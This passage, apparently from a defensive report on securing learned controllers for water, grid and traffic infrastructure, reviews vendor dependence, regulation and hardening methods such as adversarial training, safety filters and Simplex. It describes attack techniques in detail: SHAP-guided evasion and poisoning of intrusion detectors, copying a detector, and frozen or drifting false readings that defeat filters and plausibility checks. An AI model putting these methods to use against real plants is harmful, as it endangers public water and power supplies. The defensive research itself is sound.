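The town also depends on the vendor when its plant changes. If it installs a larger pump, somebody may have to retrain the policy. A rival firm can't easily do this without the reward function, the simulator and the training code, so the vendor can charge more. If the vendor goes out of business, the town is left with a policy trained for the plant as it was before the change. Publishing everything would only partly solve this, because a small town would still need to find and pay someone who could use it.

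Researchers also withhold material, which makes models harder to test. In *Attacking Learning-based Models in Smart Grids*, a 2026 dissertation at the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology, Sánchez Collado surveyed 34 studies of attacks on learned models in power grids. Six of them (18%) supplied code, compared with 39% of machine-learning papers at leading security conferences. Only one of the six programs ran without repairs. A utility that wants to try a published attack on its own model will usually have to rebuild it first. The extra work slows attackers too, but a capable attacker has to rebuild only one attack, while a utility would want to test against many.

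### When explanations help attackers

Operators can diagnose faults faster with explanation tools, which estimate how much each input contributed to a model's output. If a pump stops, for example, a tool called SHAP might attribute the decision mostly to the electricity price, and staff could conclude that the policy was probably working as intended. Sánchez Collado investigated whether attackers can use the same tools.

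The experiments used a laboratory in Karlsruhe that connects simulated solar, wind and battery plants to real PLCs. The laboratory also has a digital substation built from several manufacturers' equipment. The experiments mainly targeted models that monitor a grid, including intrusion detectors and a classifier of power supply disturbances.

In the evasion test, the attacker knew everything about an intrusion detector, in line with Kerckhoffs's principle. Explanation tools identified the two most influential of six traffic features. Changing those two cut the share of flooding attacks detected from 95% to zero for one model and to 1% for another. For attacks that falsified data, the first model's detection rate fell from 89% to zero, but the second's rose to 100%. The test altered the detector's inputs directly rather than sending real messages over the network.

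Six features make only 15 pairs. Sánchez Collado tried them all, and the pair SHAP had ranked highest did the most damage, so an attacker able to test all 15 would have found it without SHAP. A model with 640 inputs has more than 200,000 pairs, so SHAP would save an attacker much more work there.

In the poisoning tests, the attacker added noise to selected training inputs to make the model classify disturbances or network attacks as normal.

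| Target | Inputs altered | Accuracy | Cases wrongly passed as normal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power-disturbance classifier | None | 98.2% | 26 |
| | 160 chosen at random | 69.5% | 1,063 |
| | 160 chosen with SHAP | 79.7% | 1,056 |
| | 43 on which SHAP and a second tool agreed | 97.1% | 276 |
| Substation intrusion detector | None | 99.5% | 81 |
| | 8 chosen at random | 99.4% | 97 |
| | 8 chosen with SHAP | 99.0% | 194 |

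The substation detector provides the best evidence that explanations help attackers. Choosing inputs with SHAP rather than at random doubled the number of attacks that got through, with the same number of inputs altered. For the disturbance classifier, SHAP caused no more of the intended errors than random choice. When the SHAP attack altered 43 inputs, the intended errors rose tenfold while accuracy barely fell. Accuracy may have held up because the attack altered fewer inputs, but Sánchez Collado did not report a random attack on 43 inputs for comparison. The results also varied widely between runs, with an average of 276 and a standard deviation of 372. A third model, which monitored another substation protocol, made none of the intended errors with either SHAP or random choice.

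An attacker copied a detector by watching network traffic and inferring the detector's verdicts from whether the operators reacted. The attacker already knew what kinds of features the detector used, for example from an insider. Explanation tools run on the copy showed that the detector relied heavily on a harmless type of message. The attacker then replayed a few more of those messages while the operators collected training data. A 1% increase cut the detector's accuracy from 98.9% to 92.4%, and a 5% increase cut it to 68.4%. By comparison, a detector that labeled everything an attack would have scored about 62% on that dataset.

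In these attacks, the attacker ran the explanation tools itself, on the target or on a copy, so the operator could not have stopped them by keeping its own explanations private. Another experiment showed that attackers don't always need explanations. A laser shone on the display or indicator lights of three industrial devices misled a camera system that read them, and this worked on all three devices whether the laser was aimed with an explanation tool or swept around blindly.

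Sánchez Collado also tested a replaceable secret, a new random device address for each connection. One detector's accuracy fell from 99% to 95% on ordinary traffic, but deliberate evasion still reduced it to 13%.

These results only partly apply to controllers. A detector fails as soon as it misses an attack, but a controller misled for one step can often correct itself at the next, so the attacker must keep up the deception while the plant responds. Explanations are likely to help an attacker most against controllers with many inputs, such as the battery controller, and would have added little at the simulated traffic signal, where a fixed rule already worked. Of the 34 surveyed studies, only seven attacked reinforcement learning, and only one, Sánchez Collado's own earlier work on an intrusion detector, used explanation tools.

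### The European Union's AI Act

The AI Act classes an AI system as high-risk if it is meant to be a safety component in running critical digital infrastructure or road traffic, or in supplying water, gas, heating or electricity. As of December 2026, the duties for these systems have not taken effect, because the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed their start from August 2026 to 2 December 2027.

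The same regulation narrowed the definition of a safety component to exclude systems that only improve performance or efficiency without affecting safety, but the definition includes any system whose failure would endanger health and safety. A pump scheduler sold to reduce electricity bills could be classified either way. If its failure could leave a hospital without water, it should count as a safety component. The vendor might reply that fixed limits outside the policy would keep the tank from emptying. An introductory passage in the original Act describes safety components in infrastructure as parts that the system does not need to function. That reading would exclude many controllers, and it is uncertain how regulators will resolve the question.

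Article 15 requires high-risk systems to be accurate, robust and secure. Vendors must address threats including poisoned training data, tampered pre-trained components, inputs designed to cause mistakes, and attacks on confidentiality, where appropriate. Concealment could be one measure against model theft, but it would not show that a controller can withstand misleading readings. Vendors can meet the article's cybersecurity requirements by complying with the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's security law for digital products.

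The EU AI Act requires the vendor to document its system's design, training and testing in enough detail for authorities to assess compliance. Small and medium-sized firms can use a simplified form. Authorities can request training data and, as a last resort, source code, and must keep trade secrets confidential. But for infrastructure systems the Act normally lets vendors check their own compliance, so nobody outside the firm has to read the documentation before the product goes on sale.

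Operators receive instructions that cover the system's purpose, its tested accuracy and robustness, and known circumstances that could create risks. They have no general right to the weights. If an operator turns an AI product that was not high-risk into a high-risk system, it takes on the vendor's duties. The original vendor must then supply documentation, describe known failures and give access for testing. A vendor can avoid these obligations by clearly specifying that customers must not make the product high-risk.

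Most types of high-risk system will be listed in a largely public EU database, but safety components in critical infrastructure go into national registers instead, a rule the 2026 amendments left unchanged. The Act also gives the public no right to an explanation of an individual decision by one of these components. It requires vendors to disclose a good deal of information to authorities, some to operators and very little to the public.

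Older products may remain exempt from these duties for years. If a vendor lawfully sells one unit before the deadline, it can keep selling the same type and model without meeting the new requirements, as long as the design does not change significantly. This gives vendors a reason to sell early and then leave the design alone, even when a redesign would make the product safer. The amendment does not specify whether retraining a policy for another plant counts as a significant change.

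### American rules on grid information

American rules for the power grid are mostly about keeping information from attackers. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) withholds critical energy/electric infrastructure information (CEII) from public-records requests. CEII covers specific engineering, vulnerability or detailed design information that could help someone plan an attack, but not a facility's general location. A researcher or company with a legitimate need can apply for access, and must normally sign a non-disclosure agreement.

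CEII rules govern what FERC holds, while utilities' own files fall under CIP-011, one of the standards that the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) writes for the bulk power grid. The standard requires utilities to identify and protect information that someone could use to access or threaten their more important control systems, and to prevent anyone from recovering that information from equipment they reuse or throw away.

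Regulators did not write either rule with learned policies in mind. A training simulator with precise line data would probably qualify for protection under both. Weights might also qualify if they would help someone mislead a grid controller, and a utility would then have to wipe them from any control-room computer it discarded. Neither rule covers a town's waterworks or traffic signals, or requires a vendor to explain its controller to the utility that bought it. The rules do protect the kind of plant information that attackers of real systems have needed most.

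### Disclosure by tier

Hall and colleagues write that security researchers generally prefer graded disclosure, in which different people learn different things at different times. The table applies this idea to learned controllers.

| Group | What it needs | What it can do without |
|---|---|---|
| Public | What the controller does, what happens if it fails, past accidents | Weights, plant drawings |
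| Researchers under agreement | The policy, its reward, a simulator of an invented plant | The real plant's dimensions and network addresses |
| Auditors | Weights, code, reward, training data, the right to repeat the training | Working passwords and keys |
| Operators | Inputs, limits, known failures, test results, a way to have the policy retrained | The vendor's unrelated research |

People can rarely choose another water supplier, which is a good reason to tell them how theirs is run. But a public list of plants with learned controllers could help attackers choose targets, although vendors already name many of their customers in advertisements and AI tools make the names easy to collect. A utility can describe its manual backup in general terms without publishing its staff rota.

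The case for publishing weights is weaker for a controller built for a single chemical plant, because few volunteers would review them and hiding them can reduce the damage from an attack. Publishing the weights of a traffic-signal model used in many cities would do more good because more people would review them.

Researchers could find many faults using an invented plant, although some would not occur at the real plant and others would occur only there. Vendors may worry that a researcher will leak the policy, while researchers may worry that a confidentiality agreement will let the vendor suppress their findings. Coordinated disclosure addresses the researchers' concern by giving the vendor private notice first and allowing publication after a delay. Plants may need longer delays than ordinary software does, as TETRA's users did.

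Auditors need the most access, because the results on backdoors show that examining the finished weights may not reveal one. Ideally, they would repeat the training themselves with random numbers they chose, which would also give the utility a freshly trained policy to install. This would be expensive, and an audit firm that kept copies of fifty controllers would be a target for thieves. Auditors could reduce that risk by working on the vendor's premises and taking no copies away.

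Vendors have some reason to limit what operators receive, since a small utility may store files on a poorly protected office computer and a rival might obtain them. But the operator has to deal with the consequences when the controller fails. It needs a list of the gauges that the policy uses, because staff have to check those first when the pump stops. It can do without access to the weights if another firm could retrain the policy in an emergency.

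## Hardening the controller and limiting what it can do

When an audit finds a fault in a policy, secrecy is a poor remedy if attackers may already know the design. Engineers can use robust training, which makes the policy's actions change less in response to false readings. They can also use runtime assurance, which places a simple, checked mechanism between the policy and the pump to block dangerous commands. Both are meant to work even against an attacker who has the policy's weights.

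### Practising under attack

In adversarial training, a controller practises while something attacks it. If θ stands for the controller's weights and θ′ for those of a learned attacker, the aim is

max over θ of [ min over θ′ of J(θ, θ′) ]

where J is the controller's expected total reward. The inner part finds the most harmful attacker for a given controller, and the outer part finds the controller that does best against its own worst attacker. Hiding θ plays no role, because the attacker in the formula already adapts to it.

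Pan and colleagues used a simpler version to harden the KAIST grid controller on the larger grid. They trained an attacker once, froze it, and gave the controller 100 more rounds of training while that attacker cut power lines. Starting from a trained controller helped a lot, because training from scratch under attack was difficult. The table shows how many of the 864 steps each version lasted before a blackout.

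| Line cuts during training | No attack | Random cuts | Learned cuts |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 738 | 65 | 46 |
| Random | 746 | 102 | 24 |
| Learned | 864 | 308 | 333 |

The hardened controller kept the grid running under learned cuts for about 28 hours instead of four. Its score under these cuts rose from −76.5 to −39.0, on a scale where a controller that does nothing scores 0 when nobody attacks. Hardening also raised the score without an attack from 41.2 to 56.3. Training against random cuts gave no protection against learned ones.

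These results don't show how the hardened controller would perform against an attacker who had studied it. Pan and colleagues left the full max-min problem for later work and did not report testing the hardened controller against an attacker retrained against it. Kerckhoffs's principle calls for that test, and a retrained attacker might find other lines to cut.

### Penalising overreaction

Adversarial training can also ruin a controller. In *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020) tried it on simulated walking robots whose sensor readings an attacker could falsify slightly. The robots trained under attack could barely walk, even when nobody was attacking them.

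Zhang and colleagues proposed state-adversarial regularisation instead, which penalises a policy during training for reacting strongly to small changes in its readings. They justified it by proving a limit on the harm an attacker can do:

loss of expected reward ≤ α × D

Here D is the largest change that any permitted falsification can make to the policy's action probabilities, on a scale from 0 to 1. The constant α depends on the largest possible reward per step and on the discount factor γ. The limit is very loose: with γ = 0.99, α is about 19,800 times the largest reward per step, while no attack could lower the controller's total discounted reward by more than 200 times that amount. The limit is therefore informative only if D is below about 0.01, which makes it more useful as a reason to keep D small than as a guarantee.

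For a controller with one output, such as a pump speed, the penalty is

κ × ½ × sum over s of [ max over ŝ of (μ(ŝ) − μ(s))² ÷ σ² ]

where s is a true observation, ŝ is any false version within the permitted range, and μ is the speed the policy intends. σ is the size of the random variation in its actions, and κ sets how much the penalty counts.

Suppose the water level is 3 metres, the policy sets the pump speed to 50%, and an attacker can shift the reading by up to 10 centimetres. If some reading in that range would raise the speed to 80%, and σ is 10 percentage points, that observation adds ½ × 3² = 4.5 to the sum. A smoother policy that never went above 55% in that range would add only 0.125. Training favours the smoother policy unless the sharp reaction brings enough extra reward.

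The next table gives average rewards for two of the simulated robots. The right-hand column uses whichever of five attacks did the most damage.

| Robot | Training | No attack | Strongest attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | Ordinary | 3,168 | 733 |
| | Adversarial, half of steps attacked | 174 | 42 |
| | Regularised | 3,523 | 1,403 |
| Humanoid | Ordinary | 5,271 | 884 |
| | Adversarial, half of steps attacked | 234 | 98 |
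| | Regularised | 6,624 | 6,074 |

Regularisation preserved almost all of the humanoid's performance but well under half of the hopper's. The attackers had the weights, so concealment contributed nothing to these results.

Zhang and colleagues also proved that choosing some actions at random can sometimes work better under attack than any fixed rule. In their small example, an attacker reduces the normally optimal policy's reward to zero but can't affect a policy that acts at random, because that policy ignores its readings. But acting at random would usually control a pump too poorly to justify the protection.

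### Hardened cars and drones

Fan and colleagues tested both kinds of training against their recording-based attack, which does not use the target's weights. The table shows the average number of unsafe steps per episode, out of at most 300, for falsifications of the same size.

| Training | Car, circling | Drone, circling | Drone, flying a corridor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 96.8 | 43.2 | 65.6 |
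| Adversarial, three versions | 65–72 | 29–47 | 108–259 |
| Regularised, best version | 0.8 | 9.9 | 0.0 |
| Regularised, other two versions | 31–56 | 14–15 | 29 (one version only) |

Adversarial training looked much more effective against random noise. On the car-circling task, noise caused only 0.1 to 15 unsafe steps for the adversarially trained controllers, compared with 48 for the ordinary one. A vendor that tested only with noise would have overestimated the protection. On the corridor task, the adversarially trained drones did worse under attack than the ordinary drone. But the ordinary drone's figure of 65.6 understates how unsafe it was, because random noise harmed it more than this attack did.

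On the car-circling task, publishing a hardened controller would have been far safer than hiding an ordinary one. Hiding the ordinary controller's weights reduced the number of unsafe steps by only 4%, to the 96.8 in the table. When Fan and colleagues gave the attacker the weights of the best regularised controller, the attack caused 7.5 unsafe steps.

Protecting the drone that flies the corridor more than halved its reward without any attack, from 1,137 to 553. One of the three regularised versions did so badly that Fan and colleagues left it out. They also tested only one trained controller for each defence and task, so another run of the same training might give noticeably different numbers.

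Slowing down was a simpler precaution that worked well on the task of driving a car along a corridor. The slower controllers earned rewards of 721 to 794, compared with 853 for the ordinary controller. At the falsification size used in the table, they had no unsafe steps, even when the attacker had the weights. At twice that size, they had 29 to 68 unsafe steps, compared with 257 for the ordinary controller. Plant operators can also leave room for error, for example by keeping a tank below the brim, without knowing what an attacker will try.

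Fan and colleagues also tried corrupting the recordings the attacker learns from, by adding noise or mixing in random behaviour. This usually weakened the attack on the circling drone, but on the corridor task it sometimes made the attack many times stronger. A utility therefore could not rely on falsifying its published logs for protection.

### Fewer choices for the controller

Restricting a controller to a few fixed actions can protect it without special training. Broda-Milian and colleagues compared a battery controller limited to 20 charge and discharge rates with two that could set any rate. The attacker had the weights and made only small falsifications that were hard to detect. The table gives the resulting increases as percentages of the figures for a building with no controller.

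| Increase under attack | 20 fixed actions | Any rate, same algorithm | Any rate, another algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity use | 2.5 | 10.4 | 8.5 |
| Daily peaks | 6.0 | 9.3 | 27.3 |
| Fluctuations in demand | 14.2 | 15.6 | 12.3 |

The restricted controller was much harder to push into wasting electricity, though its demand fluctuated about as much as the others'. When the attacker falsified readings by a slightly larger amount, it could make an unrestricted controller charge when it should have discharged, or the reverse, at 96% of steps, compared with 26% for the restricted controller. A small false reading probably has no effect on a restricted controller unless the controller is already close to switching actions.

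Even with this protection, the restricted controller performed nearly as well in normal operation as the best unrestricted one. The comparison with the unrestricted controller trained by the same algorithm is harder to interpret, because that controller needed a different reward and 80 times as many training episodes. Still, a utility could easily try restricting the controller of a pump that needs only a few speeds.

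The same study tried a fuller form of adversarial training called ATLA, which alternates between training the controller and training a learned attacker. *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary* (2021) introduced the method. ATLA reduced the damage from every attack that Broda-Milian and colleagues tried, but the hardened controller used more electricity than the ordinary one when there was no attack and under the weaker attacks.

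One possible reason is that the attacker in training could change some readings a lot. It could shift the electricity price by 52% of its range, while the hard-to-detect attack used 3%. Broda-Milian and colleagues do not generally recommend ATLA for a home battery against attackers who have the weights. They found it more useful against attackers without the weights. They also suggest it might suit a hydroelectric plant or a large storage site, where an attack could affect the grid.

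### What a certificate covers

Tests can show only that particular attacks failed, whereas a certificate is a mathematical guarantee that covers every attack within a stated limit, including attacks nobody has thought of. A controller can do well in tests even when its actions can't be certified. Zhang and colleagues trained a policy for the video game Pong that kept a perfect score under attack, but their method could not certify any of its actions.

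*Certifying Lower Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial State Perturbations* (Li, Panda and Xiang, 2026) reviews the main methods. CARRL (2020) calculates the worst outcome each action could have given the possible error in the readings, then picks the action whose worst outcome is best. CROP (2022) calculates how far an attacker would have to shift a reading before the policy's action could change. Other methods, including the one Li and colleagues extend, guarantee a minimum total reward.

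Many of these methods use smoothing, which means deliberately adding random noise to the readings before the policy receives them. An honest reading and a slightly false one then produce nearly the same spread of inputs, so the policy behaves similarly in both cases. For noise of standard deviation σ and a falsification of size ε, the two spreads differ by at most

2Φ(ε ÷ 2σ) − 1

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If a day's performance gets a score between 0 and 1, an attacker can lower the average score by no more than this amount.

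Suppose a tank controller averages 0.9 when the noise in its level reading has a standard deviation of 10 centimetres. The formula then gives the following guarantees for a day of 288 readings.

| Falsification | Total size (ε) | Largest possible loss | Guaranteed average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 cm, once | 5 cm | 0.20 | 0.70 |
| 20 cm, once | 20 cm | 0.68 | 0.22 |
| 0.5 cm in every reading | 8.5 cm | 0.33 | 0.57 |
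| 5 cm in every reading | 85 cm | 1.00 | None |

The total size of the falsifications is the square root of the sum of their squares, so small changes add up over a day. An intruder who controls a gauge can usually alter every reading, and this certificate would then cover only shifts of around a centimetre, while a frozen gauge could be wrong by metres. Li and colleagues simplify the mathematics enough to make it tractable by assuming that the attacker alters only the first observation, on the grounds that the effects carry through the rest of the run.

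Their main contribution is to extend the guarantee to operators who care more about bad outcomes than average ones. In two standard exercises, landing a simulated spacecraft and balancing a pole, they found that training a policy to avoid risk generally raised its guaranteed minimum, especially against larger falsifications, but that too much caution lowered it again. They also studied the problem of deciding when to repair a machine, which is the closest of the three to industry but much simpler than running a plant. The method estimates the guarantees from sampled runs, so they hold with 99% confidence rather than certainty.

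A policy with a guaranteed reward can still be unsafe. It could score well on 99 days and overflow the tank on the hundredth. To rule out the overflow, an operator needs a mechanism that checks each command.

### The Simplex architecture

Runtime assurance enforces physical limits, such as the capacity of a power line, outside the policy. The best-known form is the Simplex architecture, which *GURU* (2026) traces to work by Sha in 2001. It consists of a high-performance controller that is not fully verified, a simple controller that is verified, and a decision module that switches to the verified controller when the plant nears an unsafe state.

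Engineers first used Simplex to try out new controllers on critical equipment and to update running controllers, according to *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025). Later versions extended it to security and to learned controllers. Simplex limits the learned part's authority to conditions in which the safety argument still holds, as *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) explains, but it does not make that part verifiable. The rule-based limits at Yokkaichi and the local checks on Google's cooling commands follow the same idea of limiting the controller's authority.

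Suppose a water tank, taller than the earlier one, overflows at 10 metres. The verified controller might stop the pump when the level is high. If the pump needs one step to stop and can raise the level by 2 metres in that time, the decision module has to switch to the verified controller at 8 metres or lower, because a later switch might not prevent an overflow. Below the switching level, the policy can take any action, even if an attacker has fed it false electricity prices.

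### A safety filter for the tank

A safety filter corrects individual commands instead of replacing the whole controller. Many filters use a control barrier function, a quantity h that is positive when the plant is safe and reaches zero at the limit. In Tan, Sundar and colleagues (2025), in *Secure Safety Filter*, the rule for each step is

h(next state) ≥ (1 − γ) × h(current state)

where γ is now a number between 0 and 1 that sets how quickly the plant may approach its limit, and not the discount factor. The filter sends on the permitted command closest to the one the policy asked for. If the original command already obeys the rule, the filter leaves it alone.

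For the tank, h is the remaining margin, 10 metres minus the level. With γ = 0.25, the margin may shrink by at most a quarter per step. At a level of 8 metres the margin is 2, so it must be at least 1.5 after the next step. If the policy's action would raise the level by 2 metres, the filter limits the rise to 0.5. The next step allows 0.375 and the one after that about 0.28, so the level can approach 10 metres but never reach it.

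The rule does not depend on secrecy. An attacker who knows the tank's capacity, the value of γ and every weight in the policy still cannot make the policy overflow the tank, provided that the level reading is correct, the plant model is accurate and the pump carries out the filter's commands.

If an attacker freezes the reading at 6 while the true level is 8, the filter calculates a margin of 4 and allows a rise of 1 metre at every step.

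| Step | Reported level | Rise allowed | True level afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 1 | 9 |
| 2 | 6 | 1 | 10 |
| 3 | 6 | 1 | Overflow |

The filter applies its rule correctly each time, and the tank still overflows on the third step. A Simplex decision module using the same gauge would also fail, because a reading of 6 would not trigger a switch. A check for readings that stay still while the pump runs could catch this attack, but the attacker could instead report a slow rise that looks like heavy demand from the town. The filter needs at least one measurement that the attacker cannot alter.

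### Filters that allow for false readings

With enough measurements, a filter can keep the plant safe without knowing which ones are false. *Safety of Linear Systems under Severe Sensor Attacks* (Tan, Ong and colleagues, 2024) assumes an attacker who knows everything and can falsify several sensors at will. The filter works out every state the plant could be in given the readings, then chooses a command that is safe for all of them. The 2025 version adds ordinary measurement noise, which turns each possible state into a small region.

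Suppose the tank has two gauges, reading 6 and 8, and the engineer assumes that at most one is false. A rise of 1 metre would be permitted if the true level were 6, but only 0.5 if it were 8. Either reading could be the true one, so the filter allows 0.5. If a third gauge also read 8, the reading of 6 would have to be the false one.

The attacker can also exploit this protection. If the true level is 5 and the attacker sets one of two gauges to 9.9, the filter allows a rise of only 2.5 centimetres per step, and the town may run short of water during a fire. Suppose the filter also guards against an empty tank, and one gauge shows nearly full while the other shows nearly empty. When the filter must allow for uncertain demand as well, there may be no command that is safe in both cases.

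Tan and colleagues prove that their 2025 filter keeps the system safe only if a suitable command always exists, which they say is hard to check in general. They tested it on a drone with duplicate measurements of position and speed. When they attacked its sensors, the drone behaved unsafely without the filter and safely with it. When no command satisfied the filter, they told the drone to stop moving, a cautious choice for a drone in a fenced area. A water tank has no equivalent command, because it keeps draining when the pump stops.

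### A test on simulated power grids

Researchers have mostly tried these filters on drones, vehicles and standard control exercises. Malik (2026) reports a quantitative test on infrastructure in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Runtime Safety Shielding for Power Grid Operation*. The policy can either disconnect one line or do nothing. Before each action takes effect, a filter simulates the grid one step ahead and, if the action would overload a line, replaces it with doing nothing.

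Malik took a line out of service at the start of each run on a 14-bus grid. Runs could last at most 200 steps. A peak loading above 1 means a line carried more than its limit.

| Controller | Steps survived | Peak loading | Rejected actions per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary policy | 50 | 1.21 | 0 |
| Ordinary policy with filter | 158 | 1.14 | 23.6 |
| Two-level policy with filter | 200 | 0.85 | 0.25 |

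The filter tripled the ordinary policy's survival time but did not keep the lines within their limits. It could block an action that would cause an overload, but its fallback, doing nothing, does not relieve an overload that the outage has already caused. A fallback must be able to return the plant to safety as well as avoid making things worse. The two-level policy, which sets broad goals for the grid's layout and leaves the checks to a lower level, seldom needed the filter.

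On a larger grid without forced outages, the filter gave no measurable benefit. The ordinary policy survived every run without it. With the filter, which rejected about 19 actions per run, peak loading rose from 0.88 to 0.91.

These figures deserve less weight than those from the more complete studies. Malik's paper is an unfinished draft that still contains an instruction to insert the charts, and its descriptions of the filter are not fully consistent. The test also used true readings from a damaged grid, so it doesn't show how the filter would perform if an attacker falsified them.

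### The price of caution

A safety filter needs a plant model to predict what each command will do. For the tank, the filter must predict demand. If it predicts that the town will draw 1 metre of water per step but the town draws only 0.2, the level rises 0.8 metres more than predicted. A permitted rise of 0.5 metres then becomes 1.3, which takes the level from 8 metres to 9.3, and a second such step takes it past 10.

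The engineer can prevent this by making the filter assume the worst error every time. The predicted rise plus 0.8 metres must then be no more than a quarter of the margin. Above 6.8 metres, only a predicted fall meets that condition, so the tank drains whenever demand is as expected, and nearly a third of its capacity goes unused. With γ = 1, the tank could safely fill to 9.2 metres, but the filter would cut the pump abruptly near the top instead of slowing it in advance.

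*Tunable Real-Time Safety Filters via Set-Based Control Barrier Functions* (Wabersich, Berkel and colleagues, 2025) presents a filter for industrial equipment that has one such setting, which controls how early the filter intervenes. The filter's guarantee holds as long as disturbances stay within a known limit. The paper also offers a faster learned approximation for equipment that has little time to compute, but the guarantee applies only to the exact version.

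Engineers without a reliable plant model can fit one to data, as *Koopman Control Barrier Filters in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) does, but errors in the learned model then become errors in the filter. A filter also can't enforce a limit that nobody wrote down. On some tasks the study's filters don't cover every limit, so it counts violations of all limits separately from violations of those the filters protect. If the plant is already outside a limit when a filter takes over, the filter can only steer it back towards its limits. In the standard benchmark the study uses, about two-thirds of the three-dimensional drone runs started outside a limit until the researchers changed the settings.

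Filters can also disturb normal operation. *Safe Policy Optimization via Control Barrier Function-based Safety Filters* (Chen, Mestres and colleagues, 2026) lists endless cycling, runaway motion and settling in the wrong place among the possible effects. A vehicle might stop in front of an obstacle because its controller keeps commanding it to drive straight on and the filter keeps blocking the command. The paper's method tunes the controller and the filter together. It removed such stopping points in simulations, but it applies only to linear systems.

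Jäger, Friedrich and Seyffer (2026), in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, note that filters can make a system chatter, or switch rapidly back and forth, which would wear out a pump. They prefer Simplex but acknowledge that it lets the learned controller operate only where engineers have proved that the fallback can recover. A cautious proof leaves the learned controller little room. They therefore prepare several fallback controllers and use the one that suits the current conditions. This method kept a simulated robot safe when they introduced faults.

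*Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) points out that the fallback can also reduce performance. If the tank's fallback doesn't account for electricity prices, an attacker who can trigger it at will can cancel the savings that justified buying the learned controller. Robust training helps because it makes the policy less likely to approach the limits. It also addresses attacks that a filter would let through because they break no physical limit, such as making a building's battery charge at the most expensive hour.

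### Faults in the fallback

Runtime assurance relies on a small filter program instead of a large neural network, but that program can be wrong too. An engineer might enter the tank's height as 10 metres when the overflow pipe is at 9.5. The filter would enforce the wrong limit, and operators might not notice until the learned controller first filled the tank to the overflow pipe.

A second copy of the same filter would not help. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) explains that copies can share design faults, and recommends backups that use different methods or different kinds of sensor. *GURU* reports similar experience from nuclear plants, where software faults common to identical copies are the most worrying cause of simultaneous failure, and the established defence is to use different designs. For the tank, that could mean pairing the filter with a mechanical float switch that cuts power to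 the pump, since the two share neither software nor a gauge.

If the filter runs on a PLC that an intruder has taken over, the intruder can change the limit or send commands to the pump without going through the filter. The attackers behind Triton targeted this kind of protective layer, and those who reprogrammed PLCs at American utilities in 2026 could also have removed any software filter running on them.

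## Measures around the controller: sensors, networks, suppliers and manual operation

A safety filter fails if an intruder feeds it false readings or takes over the PLC that runs it. Operators also have to protect the gauges, networks and computers around the controller, and keep a way of running the plant without it. The table lists the main measures. None of them requires the operator to keep the policy secret, and most would also protect a plant with a hand-written controller.

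| Measure | Attack step it blocks | What can still get through | Evidence of effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authenticated readings | Changing a reading on its way to the controller | Tampering with the gauge itself | Cryptographic theory |
| Independent sensors, plausibility checks | Keeping up a false picture of the plant | Small errors; false readings from every sensor at once | Simulations |
| Taking devices off the internet | Reaching a PLC from outside | Entry through the office network or a supplier | Incidents, surveys |
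| Segmentation, one-way gateways | Moving from the office network to the plant | Infected laptops, dishonest staff | Incident reviews, without figures |
| Signed models | Swapping the policy's weights | A backdoor planted before signing | Expert advice |
| Hard-wired safety devices | Turning a bad command into physical damage | Harm that crosses no guarded limit | Engineering practice |
| Practised manual operation | Turning a loss of control into a loss of service | Attacks that nobody notices | Incidents, surveys |

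### Checking that a reading is true

A gauge authenticates each reading by attaching a short code computed from the reading, a counter and a secret key. The controller has the same key and rejects any reading whose code is wrong. An intruder on the network without the key cannot produce the right code for a false level, and the counter lets the controller detect old readings that are sent again. If the key leaks, the operator can replace it. The code does not protect against someone tampering with the gauge's float, because the gauge then computes a valid code for a false level.

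Encrypting the readings is not enough by itself, since attackers could alter encrypted TETRA messages without the key. Many older gauges can't do the calculation, so the operator has to install a separate device beside them. The Australian Signals Directorate's *CI Fortify* (2026), written with American and other agencies, advises operators to treat any link from a telecoms company as hostile. It recommends dedicated encryption devices over the encryption built into industrial equipment.

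A plausibility check compares readings with what is physically possible. If the pump is off and the town draws 40 cubic metres an hour, the level in the 100-square-metre tank should fall by 40 centimetres an hour. A gauge that stays at 3.5 metres for an hour is therefore faulty or false. The check has to allow for meter errors. If both flow meters are accurate to 5%, the predicted change could be wrong by 5 centimetres an hour while the pump is running. An attacker who knows this could make the false reading drift from the true level by almost that much each hour and be nearly 1.2 metres off after a day. If an operator reads the level from a painted scale on the tank every eight hours, the error can reach only 40 centimetres before someone has a chance to notice it.

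The check also fails if the attacker falsifies the flow meters to match, just as a well-chosen set of false readings passes the bad-data test on a power grid. The operator therefore has to protect some readings from tampering. At the junction where 80 megawatts arrive and 30 and 50 leave, securing any two of the three meters exposes a false reading from the third. In general, an operator has to secure as many well-chosen readings as the grid's state has unknowns, which is 117 in the simplified model of the 118-bus test network. Securing them would be expensive, but it would work even if the attacker had an exact model of the grid.

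A small utility can do something similar with a pressure gauge at the foot of the tank, on its own cable. At a true level of 3.5 metres it should show about 0.34 bar. CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025) recommends training staff to check an AI system's output against other sensors and their own senses. This is expert advice with no data on its effect, but people do notice things. In the SANS Institute's 2026 survey of industrial security practitioners, human operators noticed 20% of reported incidents, according to Hinton (2026), in *Could The Plant Run By Hand After A Cyberattack?*

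### Fewer ways into the plant

Removing PLCs from the internet would have stopped the attacks on American water utilities that the FBI and EPA described in July 2026. The search firm Censys counted 134,000 industrial control hosts that anyone can reach online, according to Ampyx Cyber's *AI Attacks on OT*. The consultancy argues that plants can't patch software within days, as automated attacks would require, but can control what is exposed. CISA's *Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks* (2026) found that AI attack tools increase the speed and scale of intrusions but exploit the same weaknesses as before. Its first recommendation is to limit internet-facing equipment.

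Unauthorised external access accounted for half of all incidents in the SANS Institute's *2025 State of ICS/OT Security Survey* (2025). The survey also found that 31% of organisations had no central inventory of their remote access points (Dragos, 2025). An operator that puts everything behind one gateway must protect the gateway itself, since 24% of the incidents in the 2026 survey involved an exploited firewall or similar device.

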